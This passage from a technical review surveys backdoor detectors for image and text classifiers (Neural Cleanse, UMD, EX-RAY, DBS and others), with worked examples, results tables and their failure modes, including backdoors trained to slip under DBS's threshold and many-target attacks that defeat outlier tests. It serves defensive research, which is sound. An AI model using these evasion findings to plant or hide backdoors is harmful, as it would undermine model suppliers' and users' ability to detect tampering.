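|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Steps | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Steps with Differential-Middle-Slice | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Neural Cleanse already found 95% of the CASSOCK targets, so the improvement on HCB is better evidence for the method. The second stage did not help on the striped images, probably because a trigger that covers the whole image can't be narrowed to a few locations. In a face recogniser with four kinds of trigger, some limited to a few victim classes, Isolate Trigger found 89% of the targets.

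The second stage takes 541 seconds per face image, so Sun and colleagues use it only on classes that Steps has marked as suspicious.

A more serious problem is that Isolate Trigger also found strong triggers in clean models. These triggers worked on 81% of digit images, 74% of traffic-sign images and 90% of face images. Sun and colleagues regard them as natural weaknesses worth repairing, which is reasonable if the user intends to keep the model, but they would be false alarms for a user deciding whether to trust its supplier. Sun and colleagues don't report how often the method flags a clean model.

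## When the size test gives the wrong verdict

Neural Cleanse can reach the wrong verdict even when it finds every planted trigger, because it compares each mask only with the model's other masks. If the model in the first worked example were clean and its smallest mask had size 76 instead of 16, the median would still be 98.5 and the MAD would still be 6, so the smallest mask would have an index of 22.5 / 8.9, or about 2.5. This exceeds the threshold of 2, so Neural Cleanse would report a backdoor, although the mask is only 23% smaller than the median.

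### One threshold for many classes

Neural Cleanse applies its threshold to every class and raises an alarm if any class exceeds it. If the sizes of clean masks followed a bell curve, any one class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the middle. At least one class would do so in about 21% of clean models with ten classes and about 63% of clean models with 43 classes.

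Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, correct for this by raising the threshold with the number of values compared, N:

θ = Φ⁻¹((1 − β)^(1/N))

Here β is the share of clean models that the defender is willing to flag, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For β = 0.05, the threshold is 2.57 with ten values and 3.04 with 43. The mask of size 76 would narrowly pass.

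In the UMD tests, Neural Cleanse was set to flag 5% of clean models. It flagged 40% of those trained on CIFAR-10 and 10% of those trained on traffic signs. The number of classes can't explain this difference, since the traffic-sign dataset has more classes. But there were only ten clean CIFAR-10 models, so the true rate for CIFAR-10 could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

Wang and colleagues argued that the 23 extra classes flagged in their largest face recogniser really are more vulnerable, but their faster scan of the same model flagged only 9 clean classes. Whether a class counts as vulnerable therefore depends partly on how the scan estimates the normal trigger size.

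### Large triggers

Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on the traffic signs from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels, and the reconstructed trigger grew with it. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the reconstructed trigger's mask was about as large as those of the clean classes, and the index fell below 2.

The limit depends on how large the clean masks are. Wang and colleagues could detect triggers covering up to 39% of the image in the face recogniser with 1,283 people, but only 18% in the digit recogniser. They explain that with more classes, it generally takes a larger change to push every image into a clean class, so a larger planted trigger can still stand out.

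### Several target classes

Now suppose that six of the ten classes are backdoor targets, with masks of 14 to 19, and the four clean classes have masks of 95, 97, 100 and 104. The median falls to 18.5 and the MAD to 4. The smallest mask has an index of only 0.8. The clean masks have indices of 13 or more, but Neural Cleanse ignores masks larger than the median, so it flags none of the ten classes.

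In practice, the test fails before half the classes are targets. Wang and colleagues planted a separate trigger for each of several target classes and measured how many targets the test could handle:

| Model | Classes | Most targets detected | Share of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 8 | 18.6% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 24 | 36.9% |
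| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 375 | 29.2% |

Every small mask lowers the median and increases the MAD, which helps explain the low limit for traffic signs. If clean mask sizes follow a bell curve, a trigger whose mask is three standard deviations below the clean average has an index of about 2.9 when it is the only trigger among 43 classes, but about 2.0 when there are eight such triggers.

The search itself still worked in the traffic-sign models, where every target class had a smaller mask than every clean class and the reconstructed triggers looked like the planted ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect the triggers by eye or patch every class. When all 43 classes were targets, patching them all reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

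An attacker can also plant many backdoors, sometimes without making the model less accurate. The digit, traffic-sign and PubFig models could hold a trigger for every class with no loss of accuracy. In the YouTube Face model, the triggers became less reliable once more than 15.6% of classes were targets.

### Leaving the suspects out of the comparison

UMD keeps the comparison but tries to remove the backdoored classes from the baseline. It is designed for attacks in which one trigger sends different victim classes to different targets. It reconstructs a trigger for every pair of victim and target classes, then tests each trigger on the other pairs. A trigger reconstructed for one backdoored pair should also work for the others, because they share the same planted trigger.

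UMD groups pairs whose triggers work for one another but not for pairs outside the group. It then calculates the median and MAD only from the pairs outside the group. In the example with six targets, leaving out the six small masks restores the median to 98.5, and the scaled MAD (the MAD times 1.4826) is 3.7. A typical backdoored mask, of size 16.5, is then 22 scaled MADs below the median. UMD compares the reciprocals of the sizes, but the principle is the same.

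Xiang and colleagues tested five arrangements of victims and targets on each dataset, from a single target to a different target for every class. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models found by Neural Cleanse | 31% | 42% | 30% |
| Backdoored models found by UMD | 91% | 91% | 85% |
| Clean models flagged by Neural Cleanse | 40% | 10% | 10% |
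| Clean models flagged by UMD | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The outlier test only partly explains Neural Cleanse's misses. When every class has a different target, each target has only one victim class, and Neural Cleanse's trigger search also handles that case badly.

Choosing the group is essential to UMD. When Xiang and colleagues instead applied an outlier test to all class pairs, it flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 models, because some pairs have small natural triggers.

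### Two classes and deeper networks

With two classes, the outlier test can never flag anything. If the masks have sizes 16 and 100, the median is 58 and both masks are 42 away from it, so the MAD is also 42. The index is 42 / (1.4826 × 42), or 0.67. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* proves that the index is the same for any two different sizes, because the difference between them cancels out. Replacing the size with TABOR's score doesn't help, because the same cancellation occurs.

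A third class makes the test erratic instead. The test flags the smallest mask whenever its size is at least about three times as far from the middle size as the largest is. If the three sizes were random numbers from a fixed range, the test would wrongly flag about a quarter of clean models.

The paper also reports a test of Neural Cleanse on four large networks: VGG19, ResNet101, Inceptionv4 and ResNeXt152. For each network, the experiment used one clean and one backdoored model on CIFAR-10 and another such pair on traffic signs. The triggers were small patches that worked on over 99% of images, so Neural Cleanse should have found them. It flagged neither model in five of the eight pairs and both models in two. It judged both models correctly only for VGG19 on CIFAR-10.

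The paper attributes these failures to depth. In the deeper networks, the reconstructed triggers looked more like the target class than the planted patch, so the search probably failed too, not just the size test. But the test also failed on traffic signs with VGG19, by far the shallowest of the four networks, and eight pairs of models are too few to separate the effect of depth from chance.

Detectors that don't compare classes can also give unstable verdicts. ABS, for example, instead applies a fixed threshold to a trigger's success rate. The paper varied the share of training images that carried the planted trigger, using two networks and two datasets. ABS missed every backdoor when that share was 11% or 1.5%, although the planted triggers still worked on over 99% of images. ABS was much better at detecting ordinary patches in the BEAGLE tests, so its results seem to depend heavily on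 how researchers train the test models.

The third detector in the paper, MNTD, trains a classifier on the outputs of thousands of clean and backdoored models rather than searching for triggers. On CIFAR-10 models with patch backdoors, its AUC fell from 0.96 to about 0.5 when the clean test models were trained for eight passes through the data instead of four.

### Testing whether a trigger transfers

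A threshold on mask size has to depend on image size, because masks for 96-by-96-pixel images are generally larger than masks for 32-by-32-pixel ones. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) replaces mask size with a different measure and tests each class independently, using the same threshold for every model.

Suppose a model distinguishes cats from dogs. The detector searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify one cat picture as a dog, then applies the same change to other cat pictures. In a clean model, the change usually fails on most of them. If "dog" is the target of a backdoor, the change is probably similar to the planted trigger, which works on nearly all cat pictures.

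A search rarely finds the exact minimum, so the definition allows any change that works on the picture x and is at most a small amount ε larger than the smallest one. T(x) is the set of pictures from the same class that at least one of these changes also pushes into the other class. The expected transferability (ET) of the class is

ET = P(Y ∈ T(X))

where X and Y are two pictures drawn independently from the class. A high ET for cats means that "dog" is probably a target.

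The threshold of ½ comes from considering pictures in pairs. The changes found for two cats may work in both directions, in one direction, or in neither. Since X and Y are interchangeable, a pair that works in only one direction counts as half a success on average, which gives

ET = ½ + ½ (P_both − P_neither)

For any network and any kind of image, ET therefore exceeds ½ exactly when transfer in both directions is more common than transfer in neither direction.

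It doesn't prove that clean classes stay below ½, but a simple case shows why they might. If all the cats lay along a line, at different distances from the boundary with dogs, the change that moves a distant cat across the boundary would also move every nearer cat across, but a nearer cat's change would not move a more distant one across. Every pair would transfer in one direction, so ET would be exactly ½. With more dimensions, different cats need changes in different directions, so some pairs fail both ways and ET falls below ½.

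Xiang and colleagues prove that ½ is the upper limit for a simplified clean classifier. For real networks, they rely on experiments with six clean models. Using 50 pairs of images per model, they compared the smallest change that worked on both images with the smallest change that worked on each image separately. The shared change was usually larger, which suggests that a change that works on one image generally doesn't work on the other.

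### Results with a fixed threshold

Xiang and colleagues tested the method on two-class models made from six image datasets, using 20 clean images per class. They ran one search for small changes added to the image and another, taken from Neural Cleanse, for patches. They counted detection of a backdoored model as correct only if the detector found all of the model's target classes.

| Search | Backdoored models correct | Clean models correct |
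|---|---|---|
| Added changes | 136 of 145 | 145 of 145 |
| Patches | 103 of 105 | 131 of 145 |

Both classes were targets in 170 of the backdoored models, and the method found both in 163 of them. The outlier test could not have flagged any of these models. However, a defender who doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect would run both searches and wrongly flag about 10% of clean models.

Xiang and colleagues suspect that the false alarms come from compact features that are typical of a class and easy to reproduce in a small patch. They attribute many of the misses to the search failing to recover the main features of the planted trigger. Expected transferability can't correct this failure because it depends on the same search.

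For models with more classes, the method treats all classes except the suspected target as one. The next table shows results for five-class models made from CIFAR-10, with ten models in each column. All three detectors searched for small added changes, but only the last two compared the sizes of those changes.

| Detector | One target | Two targets | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected transferability | 10 | 10 | 10 |
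| Size, with the search's original outlier test | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Size, with the median and MAD | 6 | 2 | 7 |

On the full CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 datasets, the highest ET of any class was between 0.65 and 0.99 in nine backdoored models and at most 0.27 in three clean ones. The gap is wide, but each combination of dataset and number of targets was tested with only one model.

The method is also slow because it searches separately for each image and repeats the search from different starting points. It took a few minutes for a two-class model, but its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of classes. Xiang and colleagues therefore used only one image per class on CIFAR-100.

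Treating the other classes as one can also make the detector miss backdoors. If a trigger works on only one of nine possible victim classes, a change found for a victim image will probably fail on images from the other eight, so ET will stay well below ½. For a similar reason, the detector could miss a backdoor that uses a different trigger for each image.

In the later paper, *UMD*, Xiang and colleagues write that a threshold for transferability is hard to choose without known clean and backdoored models. They mean transfer between pairs of classes, and they did not test expected transferability. They also warn that triggers reconstructed from many images can contain ordinary class features, which transfer between clean pairs. Searching from one image at a time should reduce this risk, but the false alarms in the patch tests suggest that some of it remains.

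## When a clean model has triggers of its own

Xiang and colleagues suspect that compact class features cause their false alarms. Liu, Shen and colleagues found in *EX-RAY* (2021) that such features can be very effective triggers. They downloaded a clean ImageNet classifier and searched for a patch that would make it classify hummingbirds as juncos, a kind of small songbird. The search returned a 25-by-25-pixel patch that resembles a junco's eye and beak. When this patch was placed in the top left corner of hummingbird photographs, the model classified 78% of them as juncos.

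A natural trigger is a small pattern that changes a clean model's output because of features the model learned in ordinary training, not because an attacker planted it. A better search or a better outlier test doesn't stop a detector from flagging the clean model, because the pattern really is small and does change the output.

Liu and colleagues consider natural triggers inevitable, because a large enough piece of an image from one class, pasted onto an image from another, will make almost any model predict the first class. The minimum size of the piece depends on how much the two classes differ.

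### Signs that differ only in a symbol

The models in TrojAI's second round classify artificial traffic signs placed on street photographs. Each sign is a coloured shape with a symbol in the middle. In one clean model, two of the classes are blue octagons that differ only in their small symbols. The scanner ABS found a patch that resembled one class's symbol and made the model classify images of the other sign as that class. Both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the model as backdoored.

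Liu and colleagues report that up to 40% of the round's 552 clean training models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones. This figure probably depends on the scanner as well as the models, since ABS also flagged about 40% of the clean models when it searched for triggers of up to 900 pixels.

Raising that limit produces many more false positives. The planted polygons covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a scanner has to allow triggers of up to 3,200 pixels to find them all. At that setting, ABS flagged over 400 of the 552 clean models.

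For the third round, IARPA pushed the classes further apart with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered images. ABS raised fewer false alarms, though still many at large trigger sizes. False alarms were most common in the fourth round, when the teams received only 2 to 5 clean images instead of 10 to 20. With so few images, a detector can easily find a pattern that works on all of them.

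### Comparing the trigger with the classes

EX-RAY takes a trigger that another scanner has reconstructed and checks whether the trigger consists of features that already distinguish the target class from the victim class. Such features include a junco's beak, but usually not a purple polygon on a traffic sign.

Comparing pixels would not work well, because the same feature can appear anywhere in an image and reconstructed triggers often look like noise. EX-RAY therefore compares internal features, normally those in the second-to-last convolutional layer. Let g(x) be the features of image x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns them into a class. For a victim image x_v and a target image x_t, EX-RAY looks for the smallest mask M over the features that satisfies both of these conditions:

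h(g(x_v) · (1 − M) + g(x_t) · M) = target class

h(g(x_t) · (1 − M) + g(x_v) · M) = victim class

The mask selects features to exchange between the two images, and the exchange must swap their classifications. A mask of 1 everywhere always works, because it exchanges all the features. The search starts there and shrinks the mask by gradient descent, which is possible because values between 0 and 1 mix the two images' features. If either image begins to lose its swapped classification, the search puts more weight on keeping it and less on shrinking the mask. When there are several images of each class, EX-RAY pairs them at random, so the work grows with the number of images rather than its square.

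EX-RAY runs this search twice. The first mask, M₁, comes from ordinary victim and target images. The second, M₂, comes from victim images with and without the reconstructed trigger. EX-RAY calls the trigger natural if

Σ min(M₁, M₂) > 0.8 · min(Σ M₁, Σ M₂)

which means that the overlap is larger than 80% of the smaller mask. It reports a model as clean only if all the model's reconstructed triggers are natural.

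Suppose a layer has four features, and the model chooses between two octagonal signs, one with a star (the victim class) and one with an arrow (the target class). It picks the arrow sign when "arrow" plus "purple" is greater than "star".

| Image | Octagon | Star | Arrow | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Target | 5 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Victim with trigger A | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
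| Victim with trigger B | 5 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

EX-RAY has to exchange both "star" and "arrow" to swap the classifications of the first two images, since exchanging only one leaves a tie. M₁ therefore contains both features. For trigger A, exchanging "arrow" is enough, so M₂ contains only that feature. The overlap is 1 and the smaller mask has size 1, so trigger A is natural. For trigger B, M₂ contains only "purple", which isn't in M₁. The overlap is 0, so EX-RAY reports a backdoor.

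In real networks, the two masks can differ by chance even if the trigger is natural. EX-RAY therefore also tries each mask in the other's place. If each mask still swaps the classifications of more than 80% of the images in both directions, EX-RAY classifies the trigger as natural.

The exchange has to work in both directions because some natural triggers hide the victim's features instead of adding the target's. A search that only turned victims into targets could miss those features. In one clean TrojAI model, the trigger resembled the target's symbol, but the masks from a one-way search shared only one feature, while those from a two-way search shared many.

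### What EX-RAY corrected and what it cost

Liu and colleagues gave ABS a generous size limit so that it would miss few backdoors, then used EX-RAY to check its alarms.

| Models | Backdoored, flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY | Clean, flagged by ABS | Still flagged after EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| Round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
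| Round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| Round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| Round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| Round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

EX-RAY removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms. Liu and colleagues report that it also caused 0 to 30% more misses, but that range is the share of ABS's correct detections that EX-RAY overturned. The number of misses rose more steeply, for example from 22 to 78 for the polygons in round 2.

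EX-RAY raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points. Part of this gain came from the mix of models, because EX-RAY mainly corrects mistakes on clean models and every test had more clean models than backdoored ones. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would give gains of 8 to 20 points in the six TrojAI tests.

Adding EX-RAY to ABS also raised the AUC on TrojAI's hidden test models, from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. EX-RAY added 95 seconds per model to the 337 that ABS needed. With Neural Cleanse as the scanner, EX-RAY reduced false alarms on the round 2 models from 332 to 73, but also correct detections from 180 to 127.

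Simpler comparisons, such as the plain distance between the internal features of triggered images and those of the target class, were less accurate. In two of Liu and colleagues' examples, this distance was 0.74 for a natural trigger and 0.59 for a planted one, though the natural trigger might be expected to produce features closer to the target class's. Plain distance gives features that don't affect the decision as much weight as those that do.

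Attribution methods, which estimate how much each neuron contributes to a prediction, can restrict the comparison to the most important neurons. That restriction didn't separate the two examples either (0.21 and 0.22). Liu and colleagues explain that these methods find the features that matter for recognising a class, whereas EX-RAY needs the features that distinguish one class from another. For example, "blue octagon" may matter a great deal for recognising both signs but doesn't help tell them apart.

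The attribution method DeepLift was almost as accurate as EX-RAY on the round 2 filters (86.9% against 87.4%). The difference was much larger on the round 3 filters (68.1% against 81.2%).

### Ordinary objects as planted triggers

*Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues), a later version of the work, applies the comparison to backdoors with large triggers. In a composite attack, the trigger is a second ordinary object or person in the image. One face recogniser labelled George H. W. Bush as George W. Bush when Barbara Bush was also in the picture. A scanner has to allow very large patterns to find such a trigger, but patterns that large are easy to find in clean models too.

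Liu and colleagues tested 200 models, half of them with composite backdoors. ABS alone was 58 to 70% accurate, depending on the dataset, even with the best size limit for each. With EX-RAY and a limit of half the image, accuracy rose to between 83 and 88%. In the Bush example, the patterns reconstructed from the backdoored model and a clean one both looked like noise, but only the clean model's pattern shared many internal features with the target person.

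EX-RAY can still raise a false alarm when two classes are nearly identical, because almost any small disturbance may then change the prediction, including one that resembles neither class. It can also miss a planted trigger that resembles a real difference between the classes. For example, it classified a backdoored TrojAI model as clean when the trigger was a red polygon and the victim and target signs differed in whether their borders were red or white.

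To test this weakness, Liu and colleagues planted triggers cut from a picture of a dog, with "dog" as the target class. EX-RAY detected all the backdoored models when the trigger covered 80 or 120 pixels, but only half when it covered 200. But the 200-pixel piece already made clean models classify 70% of images as dogs, so planting it added little.

Any detector needs some assumption about how planted triggers differ from natural features. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without information about the structure of the training data, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features. The paper's method searches the training set for backdoors and assumes that the planted feature is the strongest one there. EX-RAY instead assumes that a planted trigger is foreign to the target class, which explains its trouble with the red polygon and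 the dog.

BTI-DBF and *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* also try to separate a trigger from ordinary features, but they do it during the trigger search. EX-RAY can check the output of an existing scanner without changing its search.

### Starting from a universal pattern

Lukas and Kerschbaum treated universal adversarial patterns as distractions that keep the search from finding the planted trigger. In *Universal Soldier*, Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023) start the search from these patterns. They argue that Neural Cleanse can return an ordinary feature of the target class instead of the trigger when the two are similar in size. They also argue that Neural Cleanse misses IAD's image-specific triggers because it starts from random colours and mostly adjusts the mask, leaving the colours almost unchanged.

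Universal Soldier first builds a universal pattern for each class from a few hundred clean images. It adds the current pattern to one image after another. Whenever the model doesn't assign the resulting image to the class under test, the method adds to the pattern the smallest further change that would move the image into that class. It stops when the pattern works on about 60% of the images. If the class is the target of a backdoor, these small changes should lead the search towards the shortcut that the backdoor created.

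The detector then turns the result into a mask and pattern and refines them by minimising

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) − SSIM(x, x′) + |m|

The new term, SSIM, favors changes that keep the image visually similar to the original. Finally, Universal Soldier compares the sizes of the patterns, much as Neural Cleanse does. In one backdoored network, the target class's pattern had a size of 4.49, while the patterns for the other classes averaged 53.76.

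The table shows how many models each method flagged. The ImageNet models used ten classes.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Universal Soldier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets patches, ResNet-18 (100) | 93 | 92 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, Latent Backdoor patches, VGG-16 (15) | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, IAD, VGG-16 (15) | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| ImageNet, BadNets patches (45) | 44 | 40 | 44 |
| Traffic signs, BadNets patches (30) | 30 | 30 | 25 |
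| Clean CIFAR-10 (65) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean traffic signs (15) | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Universal Soldier found every IAD backdoor, while Neural Cleanse and TABOR found none. It was also faster, taking 267 seconds in one ImageNet test, compared with 1,154 for Neural Cleanse and 2,129 for TABOR. It used 300 to 500 clean images, whereas the other two used the whole training set.

There is little evidence that it handles natural triggers better. On clean traffic-sign models, its patterns averaged 39.8 in size, compared with 181.2 for Neural Cleanse, but both methods flagged 3 of the 15 models. Shrinking every class's pattern does not help if one remains much smaller than the rest. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues suggest that some classes in larger datasets have features strong enough to work in a patch as small as a planted trigger. They tested no clean ImageNet models, so it is unclear how their method would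 handle a case like the junco's beak.

The method also missed 5 of the 30 backdoored traffic-sign models. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues attribute these errors to the small number of clean images, 300 across 43 classes, or about seven per class.

### Is a natural trigger a false alarm?

In the 2021 study, Liu and colleagues argue that a scanner should report only planted triggers. Any model that can tell hummingbirds from juncos may have a natural trigger between the two classes, and the researchers don't think the model's maker should be blamed for that. They compare backdoor scanners to virus scanners, which are of little use if they constantly raise false warnings.

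The right response also depends on where the trigger came from. Liu and colleagues would discard a model with a planted backdoor, or repair it if training a new one is too expensive. They would keep using a model with natural triggers, with some caution. They also suggest that developers publish how similar a model's classes are to one another.

They also expected natural triggers to be harder to remove, and retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models to test this. Retraining increased the average size of the planted triggers from 19 to 97 and of the natural triggers from 26 to 60. It reduced accuracy by 1.0 percentage point in the backdoored models and 2.8 points in the clean ones. These results support their expectation, but the sample is small.

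All six researchers who developed EX-RAY later contributed to *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which argues instead that natural backdoors are as dangerous as injected ones because an attacker can exploit either. By its definition, a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it classifies ordinary inputs well but a single transformation makes it classify most inputs from a victim class as a target class, while people would still recognise the original class. How the vulnerability arose doesn't matter, just as a software flaw can be dangerous whether or not someone put it there deliberately.

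A search of 56 normally trained models from the internet, including some text models, found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners found at most 65. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. The patch was a fifth the size of the planted trigger used for comparison.

Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, natural patches worked on 88% of images on average, but warps like WaNet's worked on only 32%. Replacing half of the image with part of another picture had the highest success rate, 99.95%, but this result is less convincing because a person might no longer give such an image its original label.

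Tao, Wang and colleagues think the training data is the main cause of natural triggers. They made triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then tried them on models with different designs trained on the same data. Most still worked on over 70% of images. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare a natural trigger without access to the target model.

The study shows that natural triggers can be a security problem, but they aren't evidence of tampering. A scanner that counted every working trigger as a backdoor would have flagged all 56 models. A more useful scanner would report natural triggers as weaknesses and planted ones as backdoors, as far as it could tell them apart.

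### What TrojAI's tests found

The TrojAI final report also concludes that attackers could exploit natural triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs and has learned to associate sports fields with schools. The model may label a military base with a football pitch as a school, and an army that knew this could build a pitch to disguise a base. They prefer the term "natural vulnerability" to "natural trojan" because "trojan" implies that somebody intended the fault.

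Some of TrojAI's testers took each team's best detector and looked for clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly flagged. In round 2, they found only 2 among the 72 clean test models. This is far below the 40% that Liu and colleagues report, but the two figures measure different things. ABS's false alarms came from one scanner with a generous size limit, while the teams had tuned their best detectors on labelled training models. Natural triggers were evidently common in that round, but few misled most of the best detectors.

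In some other image rounds, a larger share of clean models misled at least half of the teams, such as 8% in round 3. The clean models that did so in round 4 had often undergone the strongest adversarial training, even though IARPA had introduced adversarial training to suppress natural triggers. This doesn't show that the training caused the errors, because only six clean models misled that many teams in round 4, and many others with strong adversarial training caused no trouble.

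In round 11, the testers searched for natural triggers in traffic-sign models. They optimised patches of several sizes, placing them either on the sign or in the top right corner of the image. To make the test realistic, they added weather and other effects after inserting the patch. They repeated each search five times from different starting points.

The largest patches in the corner, 48 pixels wide in a 256-pixel-wide image, usually worked well because the model treated them as the main sign. Corner patches 16 pixels wide typically worked on fewer than 20% of images. Small patches on the sign, which most resembled the planted triggers, worked better.

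Clean and backdoored models gave similar results, except that in backdoored models some small patches placed on signs worked on over 80% of images. Many of these patches were reconstructions of a planted trigger. When such a patch was made for a class that the backdoor affected, it changed the model's prediction to the backdoor's target class in 73% of cases. After the testers removed patches that shared a victim or target class with a planted trigger, the difference between clean and backdoored models largely disappeared.

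The testers also replaced the optimised patches with random noise, unfamiliar signs and plain black. Small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs almost never worked on more than 10% of images. Black patches sometimes did better, but the optimised patches were consistently the most effective. The model was therefore responding to what the patch showed, not just to the sign being covered.

Reese and colleagues conclude that the natural triggers were weaker than the planted ones, which almost always worked on every image, and that the natural triggers don't seem to have distorted the programme's detection scores. These conclusions may not hold for ordinary models, because many of the round 11 models had undergone adversarial training and their images varied much less than ImageNet photographs. The natural 22-by-22-pixel patch worked on 93.8% of ImageNet images, which makes it almost as reliable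 as a planted trigger.

A final experiment looked for natural vulnerabilities that don't involve patches at all. The testers trained a vision transformer on satellite images of about 60 types of site, such as airports and hospitals, and it reached 67% accuracy. For each type, they checked whether the error rate changed with cloud cover, location, month or time of day. They compared two groups of images using

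z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′))

where p and p′ are the groups' error rates, n and n′ are their sizes, and p* is the error rate for both groups together. A z far from 0 means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

For military facilities, z was −14.3 when the testers compared images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with images from the rest of the day. It was −15.5 for longitudes from 30 to 60 degrees east, where the model made fewer errors than elsewhere. The testers chose the time windows and regions that gave the largest values, which exaggerates the differences. That selection alone is unlikely to produce values this large.

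The two results may also reflect a single effect. If the times are recorded in UTC and the satellites pass over each place at about the same local time, the hour of the photograph depends largely on longitude. The testers assumed that location and time were independent. They also did not check whether models with larger values of z cause more false alarms.

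## Text: false signals from words and unknown target outputs

Single words can work as triggers for the same reason a junco's beak can: they are real features of the target class. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes a sentiment classifier towards "positive" even if the classifier has no backdoor, so a search for short phrases that change the output tends to return such words.

Searching for a trigger is also harder in text. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table. Gradient descent relies on small changes, but one token can't be changed gradually into another, and the gradient can't pass back through the table lookup. Trying every phrase is infeasible too. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens allows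 30,000^k triggers of k tokens, which is about 27 trillion for k = 3.

### Searching through mixtures of words

The usual way around the missing gradient is to feed the model a mixture of all the embeddings instead of a single one:

mixture = Σ α_j · e_j

Here e_j is the embedding of token j and α_j is its share. The shares are never negative and add up to 1. They can change gradually, so gradient descent works again. At the end, one share should be 1 and the others 0, so that the weighted sum is the embedding of a real token.

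*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues, searches over whole words rather than tokens. It gives every word in a dictionary a probability and adjusts the probabilities until the mixture changes the classification. The most likely words may not be triggers, so PICCOLO then tests how strongly the model responds to each one. A backdoored model has learned to detect its trigger, so it should separate texts with the trigger word from texts without it much more sharply than it would for an ordinary word.

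Mixtures of tokens also create false triggers. *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model is trained only on real tokens, so its response to a mixture of thousands of them is largely undefined. Many mixtures produce the target class with very small error on both clean and backdoored models, but don't correspond to any real word.

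Their method, DBS, controls how concentrated the mixture is. It computes each share from an adjustable number w_j:

α_j = exp(w_j / τ) / Σ exp(w_i / τ)

The number τ is called the temperature. Suppose three tokens have w equal to 2, 1 and 0. At τ = 2, their shares are 51%, 31% and 19%. At τ = 0.1, the first token's share is more than 99.99%.

A low temperature from the start would rule out the blends, but the search would get stuck on real words that don't work. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and halves it whenever the error is small enough. If the error stays too large, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a limit of 2, and randomly shifts the numbers w_j before continuing.

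A planted trigger must have a very small error, so a search that stalls at a large error has stopped at a local optimum. In most optimisation problems, there is no such way to tell a local optimum from the best solution. Shen and colleagues found that DBS gave more false alarms if it never lowered the temperature, and missed more backdoors if it never raised the temperature again.

DBS flags a model if the smallest error for any target class is below a threshold. It doesn't compare classes with one another, so it also works with two classes, but the threshold has to be chosen. Shen and colleagues fitted it to a quarter of TrojAI's labelled training models and gave the search 20 clean texts per model. The table shows accuracy on the TrojAI test models.

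| Task | DBS | UAT | ASCC | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.4% | 85.4% | 76.6% | 79.8% |
| Finding names in text | 91.6% | 89.7% | 68.6% | 63.8% |
| Question answering | 90.5% | 78.3% | 69.5% | 66.7% |

UAT uses the gradient to move from one real word to another, as TIJO does. ASCC uses mixtures of words but has no temperature schedule. DBS took about as long as UAT or ASCC, and a sixth to an eighth as long as the genetic search.

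DBS also did well on two kinds of backdoor that have no fixed trigger phrase. It reached 95% accuracy on 40 models where the trigger was a certain sentence structure, and 100% on 40 models where it was a pattern of synonyms. DBS only returns a fixed phrase, so it can't have reconstructed these triggers, and some phrase must have activated the backdoors anyway. Shen and colleagues seem to have picked the threshold for this test after seeing the errors, which would inflate the accuracy.

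They also trained models in which the trigger left a larger error than usual, to evade the detection threshold. DBS's accuracy eventually fell to between 55% and 65%, but by then the backdoors worked on only 43% to 53% of texts.

### Words that favour a class

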